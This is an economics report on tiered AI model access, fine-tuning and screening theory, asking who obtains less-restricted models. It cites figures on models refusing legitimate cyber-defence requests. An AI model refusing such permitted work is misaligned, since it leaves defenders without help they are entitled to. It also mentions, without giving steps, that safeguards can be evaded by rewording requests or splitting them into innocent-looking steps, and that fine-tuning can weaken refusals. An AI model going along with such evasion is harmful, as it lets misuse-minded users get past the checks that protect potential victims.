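# Tiered fine-tuning access as price discrimination: who obtains less-restricted AI models

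## What fine-tuning tiers sell and what makes a model less restricted

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually sell a model in more than one form. Customers can often pay extra for faster answers or to train the model further on their own data, and some can apply for a version that refuses fewer requests. Offering much the same product to different buyers on different terms is called price discrimination. Screening theory, which is part of the economics of price discrimination, is about how a seller should design its versions when it cannot tell one kind of buyer from another. For AI models, the theory matters for who gets what as well as for who pays how much, the main concern with most products, because some versions will do things for a customer that others will not.

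### Fine-tuning and safeguards

Developers build language models in stages. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model while a training procedure adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections. The resulting model has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for a particular task. Fine-tuning trains this model further on a smaller, more specific set of data, adjusting the same weights and so changing how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, gives the example of a general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images.

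Developers fine-tune their own models before release, and some let customers fine-tune them further. A version of the service that allows this is a customisable tier. A law firm, for example, might supply a few thousand of its contracts with its lawyers' comments. The provider then trains the model on its own computers and gives the firm access to the altered version. Unlike instructions written at the start of a conversation, this training changes the model's weights, so its effects last. The firm is paying to alter a model it could not have built itself, since developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

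Safeguards are the measures that limit what a model will do for a user. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. Others operate outside the model. Content filters check its inputs and outputs, and misuse monitoring checks a customer's activity for signs of harmful intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A provider can change the system without changing the model.

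Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, has these outer layers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs it with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for certain kinds of requests. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect attacks spread over many requests. None of these layers is fully reliable, and users can sometimes get a harmful answer by rewording the request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps.

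A provider can build several products on one set of weights because customers reach the model over the internet and never hold a copy. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed this arrangement early on as a way to release AI under control. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions of its top model calls Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 "two configurations" of a single model. Anyone can use Fable, but customers have to apply for Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's announcement of the November update, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists both at the same price, $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text). Anthropic does charge more for speed, and the same announcement offers a fast mode, up to 2.5 times quicker, at double those prices.

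### Three ways to end up with fewer safeguards

"Less restricted" can mean several things, and the differences matter for what a buyer is actually choosing.

A provider may train a variant of its model to refuse less. In May 2026, OpenAI gave a limited group of security specialists access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the model as "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks". The provider may instead keep the same model and loosen the filters or monitoring around it. When approved defenders use the ordinary GPT-5.5, OpenAI's classifiers block fewer of their requests but still stop work on stealing credentials or deploying malware. Similarly, Anthropic's Mythos is the same model as Fable with some of the safeguards lifted. Finally, when customers fine-tune a model for their own purposes,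 its refusals may weaken as a side effect. This fits the general observation in Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that technical guardrails become easier to get past the more customisation a model's creator allows.

OpenAI compared its versions on two security tasks. When asked for a working demonstration of a publicly known software flaw, the default GPT-5.5 declined and offered harmless checks instead, while GPT-5.5 with reduced filters wrote the demonstration. When asked to try the flaw on a live system, GPT-5.5 with reduced filters declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber complied. OpenAI chose both examples, so they show which versions it intends to be less restricted, but not how often each one refuses in practice.

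A provider that offers a retrained variant or reduced filters has decided to supply a less restricted model, and it can charge for that model, withhold it, or offer it only to people it has checked. Weakened refusals in a customised model come as a side effect of something else the customer paid for. The law firm did not ask for them and may never notice them. But sorting customers into fine-tuning tiers is a safety question because someone who cares only about weaker refusals could, in principle, be interested in a tier advertised for another feature.

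A model that refuses fewer requests can still subject its users to as much scrutiny, or more. OpenAI pairs its most permissive model with stronger identity checks and account-level controls, and Anthropic retains traffic for 30 days on both Mythos and Fable. A security tester will mostly care about refusals, and so may consider such a model less restricted. Someone planning a crime has reason to care at least as much about the record of their use, and may find the same model unattractive.

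A more permissive model may also be more capable. OpenAI did not intend the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. By late June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), an update had made the model both more permissive and more capable. It scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. A customer who chooses a model like this may want the extra capability rather than the permissiveness.

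### Menus and groups

Economists classify price discrimination by what the seller knows about its buyers. In third-degree price discrimination, the seller can tell groups of buyers apart and offers them different terms. For example, a museum might charge less to visitors who show a student card.

Sellers often cannot tell which buyers would pay more. A railway, for example, cannot see which passengers would pay a good deal for comfort, so it runs several classes of carriage at different fares and lets passengers choose. This is second-degree price discrimination, or versioning. Everyone faces the same menu of versions and prices. *Versioning in the Information Economy* (Belleflamme, 2005) describes the seller's problem as designing the menu so that each consumer chooses the package meant for that consumer. A buyer's type is what the buyer privately knows that affects the choice, chiefly how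 much each feature is worth to that buyer. Self-selection is the sorting that results when buyers of different types each pick what suits them best.

A seller has to give buyers a reason to sort themselves, and sometimes does so by deliberately making the worse version unpleasant. In slides from Google (2018), the economist Hal Varian quotes the French engineer Dupuit, who explained in 1849 why some railways ran third-class carriages with wooden benches and no roof. A roof would have cost only a few thousand francs, but the companies left it off to stop passengers who could afford second class from riding in third. Varian concludes that a seller can keep buyers in their intended tiers by adjusting the price of the better version and the quality of the worse one.

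Anthropic charges no more per token for Mythos, its less restricted model, than for Fable. That is evidence against the suspicion that, at Anthropic, the standard model's filters are deliberately over-cautious so that customers will pay more for a model with fewer restrictions.

Fast mode is a clear example of second-degree price discrimination. Anthropic charges double for it and lets customers decide whether the speed is worth the price, so it does not need to know who is in a hurry. A fine-tuning tier that is open to any paying customer works the same way. Access to Mythos looks more like a museum's student discount, with verification in place of the student card. In a narrow sense it is not price discrimination, because the price does not differ. Groups differ instead in which versions they may buy, and it is common enough to count that among the "terms" that a third-degree seller varies.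 To sort customers by group, Anthropic must check something about each applicant, whereas customers offered a menu sort themselves by what they choose.

### Wanting fewer safeguards and intending harm

Customers can have legitimate reasons to want fewer safeguards, because models also refuse legitimate requests. The best evidence is in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,390 requests that students sent to language models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Although every request came from a defender in a sanctioned event, the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 34.3% of requests for help analysing malware and 43.8% of those for help hardening a system against attack, which are among the most important defensive tasks. They also refused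 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests without such words.

Those figures come from an earlier generation of models, dating from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3), and Campbell and colleagues counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals along with outright ones. But safeguards still interfere with benign requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that such requests would sometimes trigger its classifiers, and that most requests touching on biology or chemistry would go to the weaker model for the time being. A gene therapy researcher therefore had as good a reason as a hacker to want fewer safeguards. According to the September system card, the filters raise fewer false alarms but are still expected to block some benign uses.

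This conflict arises because defenders and attackers ask for the same things. An analyst who wants to find out how a piece of malware survives a restart has to ask what its author would ask. Anthropic likewise says of its own customers that queries that are beneficial from security professionals and biologists could be dangerous from malicious customers.

Users gain little by explaining themselves to a model. In the competition data, models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. Part of this gap may arise because people explain themselves more when a request is delicate. Campbell and colleagues therefore had the refused requests reworded to leave out the claim, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, though some of that fall could come from asking a second time.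 They suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely. If so, these refusals are unhelpful to defenders but have some basis, because a liar can easily claim good intentions. Screening theory addresses the same difficulty by relying on people's choices instead of their claims, because a choice with a price attached is harder to fake.

However, a price can reveal only how much a buyer wants something, not why. A bank's security tester and a member of a ransomware gang might put the same value on a model that never refuses, and a seller who saw only their purchases could not tell them apart.

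People who want fewer safeguards are therefore a broad group. Many have ordinary professional reasons, while some, whom this report calls misuse-minded users, want fewer safeguards in order to do harm. Their share is hard to estimate. The competition data include only defenders, by design, so they don't show how many attackers send the same requests elsewhere. The group also leaves out some people with bad intentions. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email that looks identical to a benign one. A fraudster who needs only that email has no use for a less restricted model, because the standard one will write it.

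Whether self-selection brings people who want fewer safeguards, for whatever reason, into the customisable fine-tuning tiers is a separate question from whether it brings in people who intend misuse. The first depends on whether the buyers who will pay for customisation are also the ones who keep running into refusals. They may not be, since the law firm with its contracts might go years without a refusal, and a tester whom companies hire to break into their systems may have no data worth training a model on. On the second question, testers and criminals may want the same permissiveness but differ in their budgets, their alternatives, and their willingness to leave a name and a payment record with the seller. A tier could also contain a few users who intend misuse even if nearly everyone else came for the customisation and never thought about the safeguards.

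## How a menu of prices sorts buyers who differ in one respect

The standard model of a menu that sorts buyers comes from *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978). A single seller offers similar goods that differ in quality, like the railway's classes of carriage. The seller knows how tastes vary across the market but not which buyer has which taste, so it posts a menu of qualities and prices.

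### The seller's problem

Each buyer takes one unit or none. A unit of quality q at price p gives the buyer a surplus of

θq − p

where θ is the buyer's type, here a single number: what the buyer would pay for one more unit of quality. A buyer who takes nothing gets zero. That is the outside option in this model, meaning the best the buyer can do without this seller.

Supplying quality q costs the seller c(q) per unit sold. This cost is convex, so each step up in quality costs more than the one before. Eventually, another step costs more than any buyer would pay for it.

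The menu has to meet two conditions. The participation constraint requires that each buyer do at least as well with the version meant for them as with the outside option, so θq − p cannot be negative. The self-selection constraint requires that each buyer like that version at least as much as any other on the menu. If the seller ignores the second constraint, customers will buy versions meant for others.

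Sorting is possible because a buyer with a higher θ will pay more for any increase in quality. If you plot price against quality, the combinations that one buyer likes equally well lie on a straight line with slope θ, and the lines of two different types cross only once. Economists call this property single crossing. This means that an upgrade worth its price to one buyer is also worth it to everyone with a higher θ, so a high type never chooses a lower quality than a low type does, whatever the prices.

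### Two kinds of buyer

For example, suppose quality q costs the seller c(q) = q²/2, so the marginal cost, the cost of the next bit of quality, is q. Of every four buyers, three have θ = 2 and one has θ = 3. Quality is efficient for a buyer when its marginal cost equals θ, so the efficient qualities are 2 and 3.

If the seller could recognise each type, it would charge the low buyers 4 for quality 2 and the high buyer 9 for quality 3, and keep the whole surplus. If it posts these offers as a menu instead, the high buyer chooses the basic version, which gives a surplus of 3 × 2 − 4 = 2, over the top version, which gives none. To sell the high buyer the top version, the seller has to cut the top price to 7, so that both versions give that buyer a surplus of 2.

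The seller can earn even more by making the basic version slightly worse. At quality 2, the last bit of quality costs about as much to make as the low buyers pay for it, so removing it loses the seller almost nothing. It also makes the basic version less tempting to the high buyer. Each unit of quality removed lowers its value to that buyer by 3 but its price by only 2, so the seller can charge 1 more for the top version. Mussa and Rosen show that some reduction in the low buyers' quality always raises profit.

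The seller should keep cutting the basic version's quality until the loss on the three low buyers equals the gain on the high buyer. At quality q, a small further cut loses 2 − q per unit of quality on each low buyer and gains 1 per unit on the high buyer, so the seller stops when 3(2 − q) = 1, which gives q = 5/3. The basic version then sells for 2 × 5/3 = 10/3. The top version keeps its quality of 3 and sells for 22/3.

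The high buyer gets 9 − 22/3 = 5/3 from the top version and 5 − 10/3 = 5/3 from the basic one, and so is indifferent between them. In practice, the seller could cut the top price by a penny to make the high buyer prefer the top version. The low buyers get zero from the basic version and would lose 4/3 on the top one, so they choose the basic version.

| Menu | Basic version | Top version | Profit from four buyers |
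|---|---|---|---|
| Seller can see each buyer's type | quality 2 at 4 | quality 3 at 9 | 10.50 |
| Same menu, buyers choose | quality 2 at 4 | quality 3 at 9 (no takers) | 8.00 |
| Top price cut | quality 2 at 4 | quality 3 at 7 | 8.50 |
| Basic version also degraded | quality 5/3 at 10/3 | quality 3 at 22/3 | 8.67 |
| Top version only | none | quality 3 at 9 | 4.50 |

The high buyer keeps 5/3, which economists call an information rent. The seller can't take this rent because it doesn't know who the high buyers are.

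The larger the share of high buyers, the more the seller gains by degrading the basic version. With equal numbers of the two types, basic quality falls to 1. Once high buyers make up two-thirds of the market, it falls to zero and the seller stops serving low buyers, which is called exclusion. Low buyers would pay more than their version costs to make, but selling to them would force the seller to lower the price for high buyers.

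### Many kinds of buyer

With a continuous range of types the trade-off is the same. Write F(θ) for the share of buyers whose type is θ or lower, and f(θ) for the density of buyers at θ. Now suppose the seller gives slightly more quality to the buyers near θ. It can charge those buyers θ for each extra unit. But the improved version also tempts everyone above them, a share 1 − F(θ) of the market, and the seller has to lower their prices to keep them where they are. For each buyer at θ, the net gain from a unit of quality is

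θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)

Mussa and Rosen call this marginal revenue, and later writers call it the virtual value. It is the buyer's own value less the profit the seller gives up to higher types by serving that buyer. Provided that the virtual value rises with θ, the best menu gives each type the quality at which virtual value equals marginal cost:

θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ) = c′(q)

Quality therefore rises with type. The subtracted term is zero for the highest type because no type is above it, so that buyer gets the efficient quality. Every other type gets less than its efficient quality, and types whose virtual value is too low to cover the cost of any quality get nothing.

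If types are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the cost is the same as before, the virtual value is 2θ − 1. The buyer at θ = 1 gets quality 1, which is efficient, while the buyer at θ = 0.75 gets 0.5 instead of the efficient 0.75. The seller does not serve buyers below θ = 0.5, who make up half of the potential customers. A competitive market would have served them all.

The virtual value can fall over some range of θ if many buyers have a middling θ and far fewer have a slightly higher one. The formula would then assign lower quality to higher types in that range, which single crossing rules out. The seller does best by selling one version to everyone in the range and setting its quality so that marginal cost equals their average virtual value. This is called bunching. Mussa and Rosen also point out that a fixed cost for each version would reduce the continuous range of qualities to a few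 separate ones, which is closer to the menus that most companies offer.

The same mathematics applies to quantity. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Monopoly with Incomplete Information*, showed that the buyers with the highest demand buy the efficient amount and everyone else buys less than the efficient amount. Under fairly mild conditions, the price per unit falls as the quantity rises, as in "one for a dollar, three for two dollars". A volume discount can therefore screen buyers even if large orders are no cheaper to fill. They also showed that in the seller's most profitable menu, each type of buyer is indifferent between its own version and the next one down. A seller with many tiers therefore mainly has to keep customers from trading down by one step.

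### Damaged goods

In Mussa and Rosen's model, a worse version costs less to make. In *Damaged Goods*, Deneckere and McAfee (1996) studied manufacturers who deliberately damage part of their output to price discriminate, sometimes at extra expense. The best-known case, described in the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), is an IBM laser printer. In 1990 IBM released a cheaper model that printed at half the speed. A computer magazine found that it was the same printer with a few chips added to slow it down.

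McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out when selling a damaged version alongside the full one is profitable, assuming both cost the same to supply. The answer depends on what fraction of the full version's surplus (the buyer's value less the cost of supply) the damaged version retains. Damage is profitable if that fraction is smaller for high-value buyers than for low-value buyers, and never profitable if it is the same for everyone. Anderson and Dana (2009), in *When Is Price Discrimination Profitable?*, reached much the same condition in a more general setting.

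In an invented example that ignores serving costs, an unfiltered AI model is worth 100 to each of five ordinary users and 300 to each of five security testers. If filters leave the model's value unchanged for ordinary users but halve it for testers, the seller can charge 100 for the filtered model and 250 for the unfiltered one, and collect 1,750. If it sold only the unfiltered model, it could collect at most 1,500, by charging 300 and losing the ordinary users. But if the filters reduce the model's value by a tenth for everyone, the best prices for a two-version menu are 90 for the filtered model and 120 for the unfiltered one. These bring in 1,050, so the seller would do better selling only the unfiltered model.

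In the profitable case, the filtered version makes nobody worse off. The testers pay 250 instead of 300, and the ordinary users get a model they would otherwise have gone without. Deneckere and McAfee pointed out that damage can have this effect. But with eight ordinary users and two testers, a seller without a filtered version would sell the full model to everyone at 100, and introducing filters would raise the testers' price to 250.

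According to *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (2026), digital technology lets sellers create new varieties at low cost by removing or degrading features. In *Screening in Digital Monopolies*, Dall'Ara and Sartori (2024) revisit Mussa and Rosen's results for a seller that pays once to develop its best version and can then copy or degrade it for free. If buyers' values take the form θq, this seller offers a single version instead of a range of versions, and excludes the buyers who won't pay for it. This agrees with McAfee's condition, because under θq a given cut in quality reduces every buyer's value by the same fraction.

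Dall'Ara and Sartori restore a menu with several tiers by assuming that buyers value basic uses about equally but differ in how much they value advanced ones. The group of buyers who value advanced uses most then all get the same top version, and its quality is below the efficient level because the seller invests too little in developing it. The familiar result that the top buyer gets efficient quality therefore depends on the seller incurring a separate cost for each unit sold.

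### When a safeguard counts as damage

A safeguard can work like IBM's extra chips only if buyers would rather not have it. The security tester in the example would prefer a model without it, but a school that wants a chatbot for its pupils might pay extra for stricter filters. *Screening with Product Mismatch* (2026) analyses markets like this, where buyers disagree about which version is better. The seller in such a market cannot screen buyers by degrading quality, and can only steer some of them towards versions that fit them imperfectly.

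In McAfee's analysis, the two versions cost the same to supply, so a competitive market would offer only the better one, and the existence of the worse one is a sure sign of price discrimination. The equal-cost assumption may not hold for AI models. A seller whose model helps with a cyberattack may face lawsuits, lose customers or care about the victims. If so, even a company with no interest in price discrimination would restrict the model for customers who gain little from the extra freedom.

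The two explanations differ in what the company would do if it knew exactly how much each customer would pay. It could then charge each customer that amount for the full version, so it would remove filters it had installed only to sort customers but keep filters it had installed to prevent harm.

Nobody can run that test directly, and examining the filters doesn't help much. McAfee's ideal damaged product keeps all of its value for low-value customers and loses as much as possible for high-value ones. Filters that affect only cybersecurity, biology and chemistry could come close to that if professionals in those fields pay more than ordinary users. But a company worried about hacking and bioweapons would probably choose the same filters. Prices are more informative, because damaging a product raises revenue only if the undamaged version sells for more. The equal token prices of Fable and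 Mythos therefore count against the suspicion that Anthropic's safeguards are there to raise revenue. However, a seller can care about both safety and revenue, and a surcharge on a less restricted model would not by itself prove that the seller's safeguards were there to raise revenue.

### An airline experiment

All of these models work only if high-value buyers care more about the upgrade than other buyers do, which has to be checked in each market. *Second-degree Price Discrimination* (Ghili, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to check this and tries it with an international airline based in Asia.

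The airline sold seat selection to passengers who already had tickets. They could choose a seat early or in the last three days before departure, and the two versions differed only in timing. The airline had been charging the same price for both and wanted to know whether to discount early selection. In the main experiment, which covered about 71,000 bookings, some passengers saw the usual prices, some got 30% or 60% off early selection only, and others got 30% or 60% off both versions.

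The discount on both versions leaves their prices equal, so nobody has a new reason to switch between early and late selection. Any change in the mix must come from the people the discount brings in, who would not pay the full price. If they chose early selection more often than the existing customers did, that would mean high-value passengers cared more about being able to wait, and the airline could profit by charging extra for late selection.

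A 60% discount on both early and late seat selection raised sales by more than two-fifths but barely changed the ratio of late buyers to early ones, which went from 4.4 to 4.5. At the usual prices, 1.04% of passengers bought early and 4.57% bought late. With the discount, 1.47% bought early and 6.58% bought late. Ghili and colleagues estimated that passengers differed a good deal in how much they would pay to choose a seat, but that this was almost unrelated to when they wanted to choose it.

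Timing was therefore a poor way to sort them. On a scale where the existing price is 100, the best pair of prices was 151.9 for early selection and 155.0 for late selection. The best single price, 154, brought in practically the same revenue as the pair, about 10% more than the existing price. Ghili and colleagues advised the airline to raise its price by about half and not to vary it by timing, and the airline did so.

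The advice against varying the price seems sounder than the case for a 50% increase. The airline had tested only discounts, so the case for that increase depends on extrapolating the estimated demand curve well beyond the prices that passengers saw. The link between timing and willingness to pay is also uncertain. Its estimate was 0.039 with a standard error of 0.243, so there could be a moderate link in either direction.

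Still, the experiment shows that buyers can differ widely in what they will pay without giving the seller a useful way to sort them. Ghili and colleagues even cite research on news subscriptions in which the people willing to pay most read the least, so charging by use would be a mistake. They also report that studies of second-degree price discrimination have found gains of at most around 10% over a single price, and sometimes almost none. The two-type example above, where the best menu earns 8% more than the best single version, is in that range. Pricing based on detailed data about individual customers has raised profit much more, nearly doubling it in some estimates.

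### If AI tiers formed one ladder

Suppose an AI company's tiers ran from a basic model up to a customisable, less restricted one, and every customer ranked each tier above the one before it. In Mussa and Rosen's model, the customers who value quality most would then buy the top tier, whatever their motives, because a buyer's payoff, θq − p, doesn't depend on why the buyer wants quality. A ransomware gang that bought the top tier would keep an information rent, like any other high-value customer.

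Misuse-minded users who would not pay much would buy a lower tier or nothing. The share of top-tier customers who are misuse-minded would depend on how much misuse-minded users would pay compared with everyone else. In the two-type example, one buyer in four takes the top version. If half of misuse-minded users were high types, their share of the top version's customers would be twice their share of all customers. If only one in eight were high types, it would be half their share of all customers. Raising the top price drives away the buyers who value that version least, so it would keep misuse-minded users out only if they valued it less than other customers did.

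Describing buyers with a single taste parameter, θ, is a strong assumption when a product has more than one feature. Mussa and Rosen expected nearly all their results to hold when quality has several dimensions, as long as buyers' tastes follow the same order in each. For AI models, the customers who would pay most for customisation would also have to be the ones who would pay most for fewer refusals. The law firm would pay more than the security tester for customisation but less for fewer refusals, so a single θ cannot describe them both.

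## Menu pricing applied to language models and fine-tuning

*The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) adapts Mussa and Rosen's analysis to a monopolist that sells access to a language model, including fine-tuning. It shows when two customers who use the model for quite different work are the same kind of buyer from the seller's point of view. The first version, from February 2025, predicts which customers will pay to customise a model.

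### Three kinds of token

Each buyer has a range of tasks, labelled by numbers from 0 to 1, and would pay w_i for accuracy on task i. The buyer can use three kinds of token. Input tokens (x) give the model context, output tokens (y) are what it writes, including any reasoning before the answer, and fine-tuning tokens (z) are the data that adjust its weights. Input and output tokens serve one task each, but fine-tuning improves the model on every task at once. Accuracy on a task is

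x^α y^β (b + z)^γ

where α, β and γ are positive and add up to less than 1. Economists call this form Cobb–Douglas. Doubling all the tokens less than doubles accuracy, and because the terms multiply, more of one kind of token makes the others more useful.

The number b is the quality of the model before any fine-tuning. A buyer can skip fine-tuning and still use the base model, but gets no value without both input and output tokens. Every customer therefore buys both kinds of token, while only some fine-tune.

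The seller pays a constant cost for each token and cannot see what a buyer's tasks are worth. In the simpler of the paper's two cases, it sells packages with a set total of each kind of token, and buyers divide the input and output tokens among their tasks as they like.

### One number for a whole set of tasks

A buyer's type is now an entire list of task values. Screening problems with so many dimensions are usually intractable, but the Cobb–Douglas form makes this one manageable. Buyers put more tokens into the tasks they value more, in proportion to w_i raised to the power 1/(1 − α − β). Adding up the results over all tasks, a package with totals X, Y and Z is worth

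θ X^α Y^β (b + Z)^γ, where θ = (∫ w_i^(1/(1−α−β)) di)^(1−α−β)

A package's value to a buyer depends on the buyer only through θ and on the package only through the other factor, which corresponds to quality in Mussa and Rosen's model. Two buyers with the same θ therefore put the same value on each package, so they choose the same one whatever the prices.

If all three exponents are 1/4, θ is the square root of the average squared task value. A translation agency that values every task at 0.4 and a hospital that values a quarter of the tasks at 0.8 and the rest at zero both have θ = 0.4. The hospital's average value is only 0.2, but it can use all its tokens on the tasks it values. A seller of packages cannot tell these two customers apart by their choices, and would gain nothing from doing so, since they cost the same to serve and will pay the same.

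Bergemann and colleagues note that this result assumes every task responds to tokens in the same way. In practice, some tasks may gain much more from fine-tuning than others, so two buyers with the same θ could want different packages. They also assume that all buyers have suitable training data, which a security tester, for example, may lack.

### Who pays for fine-tuning

In the paper's worked example, each buyer values a share s of the tasks at w and the rest at zero. Both w and s are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The exponents are 1/4, the base quality b is 1, and each token costs the seller 1/8. The units are arbitrary, so one "token" could stand for a million. Then θ = w√s has density 2(1 − θ), so high types are rare.

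Without fine-tuning, the efficient package for a buyer of type θ has 4θ² input tokens and 4θ² output tokens. Adding a small amount of fine-tuning to this package would be worth θ²/2 per token and cost 1/8 per token, so it is worthwhile for the quarter of buyers with θ above 1/2.

The monopolist does the same calculation with the virtual value, here (3θ − 1)/2, in place of θ. The virtual value is negative when θ is below 1/3, so the seller excludes those buyers, who make up 5/9 of the total. It exceeds 1/2 only when θ exceeds 2/3, so only the 1/9 of buyers above that level fine-tune. The 3/9 between 1/3 and 2/3 get a package without fine-tuning. Monopoly pricing therefore cuts the share of buyers who fine-tune from 1/4 to 1/9, leaving those with the highest values.

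The table applies the paper's formulas to four buyers. Each package has as many output tokens as input tokens.

| Buyer's θ | Efficient: input | Efficient: fine-tuning | Monopolist: input | Monopolist: fine-tuning | Monopolist's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | not served | not served | none |
| 0.6 | 2.07 | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 6.55 | 5.55 | 3.84 | 2.84 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 6.58 |

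The seller keeps the package for the buyer at 0.6 small so that it can charge higher types more. The cheapest way to produce so little quality is to use the base model without fine-tuning, so this buyer loses fine-tuning altogether.

In this example, customers who fine-tune are a quarter of the seller's paying customers but bring in three-quarters of its revenue and just over half its profit. Someone who saw only the paying customers might miss the effect of monopoly, because the share who fine-tune would also be a quarter if everyone were served efficiently.

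These proportions come from an invented population and invented costs, but a monopolist's cutoff for fine-tuning is higher than the efficient one for any distribution in which the virtual value rises with θ. This is because the virtual value is below θ for every type except the highest.

In the paper's other case, the seller also controls how buyers spread tokens across tasks, for instance by capping the number of tasks. This raises the seller's profit in the example from 0.090 to 0.101. The seller excludes everyone who values tasks at less than 1/2, and the threshold for fine-tuning depends on how many tasks a buyer has. A buyer who needs every task done fine-tunes if they value tasks at more than 3/4, while one who needs less than a quarter of them never does. This fits the intuition that customising a model is a fixed investment, which pays off for customers who will use the result widely.

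### An upfront fee and a price per token

The seller can get the same result as with fixed packages by offering a menu of two-part tariffs, each with an upfront fee and a price per token. Buyers choose a tariff and then buy as many tokens of each kind as they want.

The tariff meant for type θ prices each token at its cost multiplied by θ/φ(θ), where φ(θ) is the virtual value. In the example, this multiplier is 2θ/(3θ − 1), which falls as θ rises. The buyer at θ = 0.6 pays a fee of 0.13 plus 1.5 times cost for each token, while the buyer at θ = 1 pays a fee of 0.71 and gets tokens at cost. A light user prefers the low fee, and a heavy user will pay the high fee to get the low token price.

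Under a standard condition on the distribution of customer types, the per-token markup in the paper's formulas is lower for more intensive users, although its abstract describes "higher markups for more intensive users". The upfront fee and the seller's profit on each customer rise with use.

In Bergemann and colleagues' model, input, output and fine-tuning tokens all carry the same markup within a tariff. Buyers therefore choose between fine-tuning and longer prompts as if they faced the seller's true costs, and they pay no special premium for customisation. Their main comparison is OpenAI's price list of January 2025, which supports their broad claim that customers pay more for more customisation and more use. But OpenAI charged more for the input and output tokens of a fine-tuned model than for those of the base model, even though, as Bergemann and colleagues note, fine-tuning doesn't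 make a model larger to run. The equal markup does not explain this surcharge, which might reflect the cost of keeping a separate version ready for one customer, or a premium that the theory does not predict.

### From fine-tuning to spending commitments

In March 2026 the three economists revised the paper and retitled it *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2026). According to the abstract, the seller's best menu consists of committed-spend contracts, in which a buyer pays for a budget and spends it on tokens priced at marginal cost. The revision also covers sellers with several models and competition from open-source models. Fine-tuning no longer appears in the title or abstract but remains a keyword.

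Slides for a talk given between the two versions, *The Economics of Large Language Models*, show how fine-tuning fits into a menu of budgets. Their accuracy formula is more general than Cobb–Douglas, but fine-tuning still multiplies the value of every task by the same factor. It therefore doesn't change θ, and buyers with the same θ still make the same choices.

In the worked example, a committed-spend contract would charge the buyer at 0.8 a price of 1.79 for a budget of 1.32. Any buyer with a budget above 0.25 would choose to spend some of it on fine-tuning. The seller would not need to offer a fine-tuning tier, because customers would sort themselves by the size of the budget they bought. If real contracts work like this, the size of customers' commitments is a better guide to who fine-tunes than the list of tiers on a provider's website.

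The slides prove that a menu of budgets beats every other kind of menu if knowing a buyer's θ reveals nothing about which tasks that buyer values most. This condition is demanding. If big spenders were disproportionately security companies, for example, a seller might earn more by setting separate terms for security work than by selling general budgets.

In the version with competition, a fringe of rivals offers a cheaper model at cost. Buyers with a low θ use only the cheaper model. Those in the middle buy just enough from the leading seller that they no longer want the cheaper model as well, and those at the top buy what they would have bought from a monopolist. Bergemann and colleagues get this result by assuming that fine-tuning improves the leader's model but not its rivals'. That assumption fits open models poorly, because anyone can download them and train them further. The result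 is a plausible account of how a seller loses low-value customers to free models, but it cannot show where customers who want to fine-tune would go.

### Selling speed instead of quality

Customers may differ more in how soon they need an answer than in how much it is worth to them. *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (Zhong, 2026) studies a provider that can produce information only at a limited speed and whose customers differ in urgency. An answer that arrives at time t is worth e^(−rt) to a customer, and each customer privately knows their own r.

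Zhong finds that the provider should give everyone the service that a customer with unlimited access would choose, and vary only how long each customer may use it. Under some further conditions, patient customers buy large allowances at a low price per unit. Urgent customers buy small allowances at a high price per unit, because a late answer is worth little to them. In an example where r is spread evenly between 1 and 2, the provider earns about 0.2 from this menu. It earns about 0.12 if it offers a more gradual learning process, which forces it to make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

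Mussa and Rosen's seller degrades the cheaper version, whereas Zhong's loses revenue by doing so. All customers in Zhong's model, urgent or patient, would choose the same way of searching for an answer, so changing the search to suit one group would not help the provider separate it from another. If urgency were the only difference between customers, a provider would sell one model with several usage limits. Zhong attributes the existence of several models, such as Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, to other factors, including differences in training costs and in what each model is good at.

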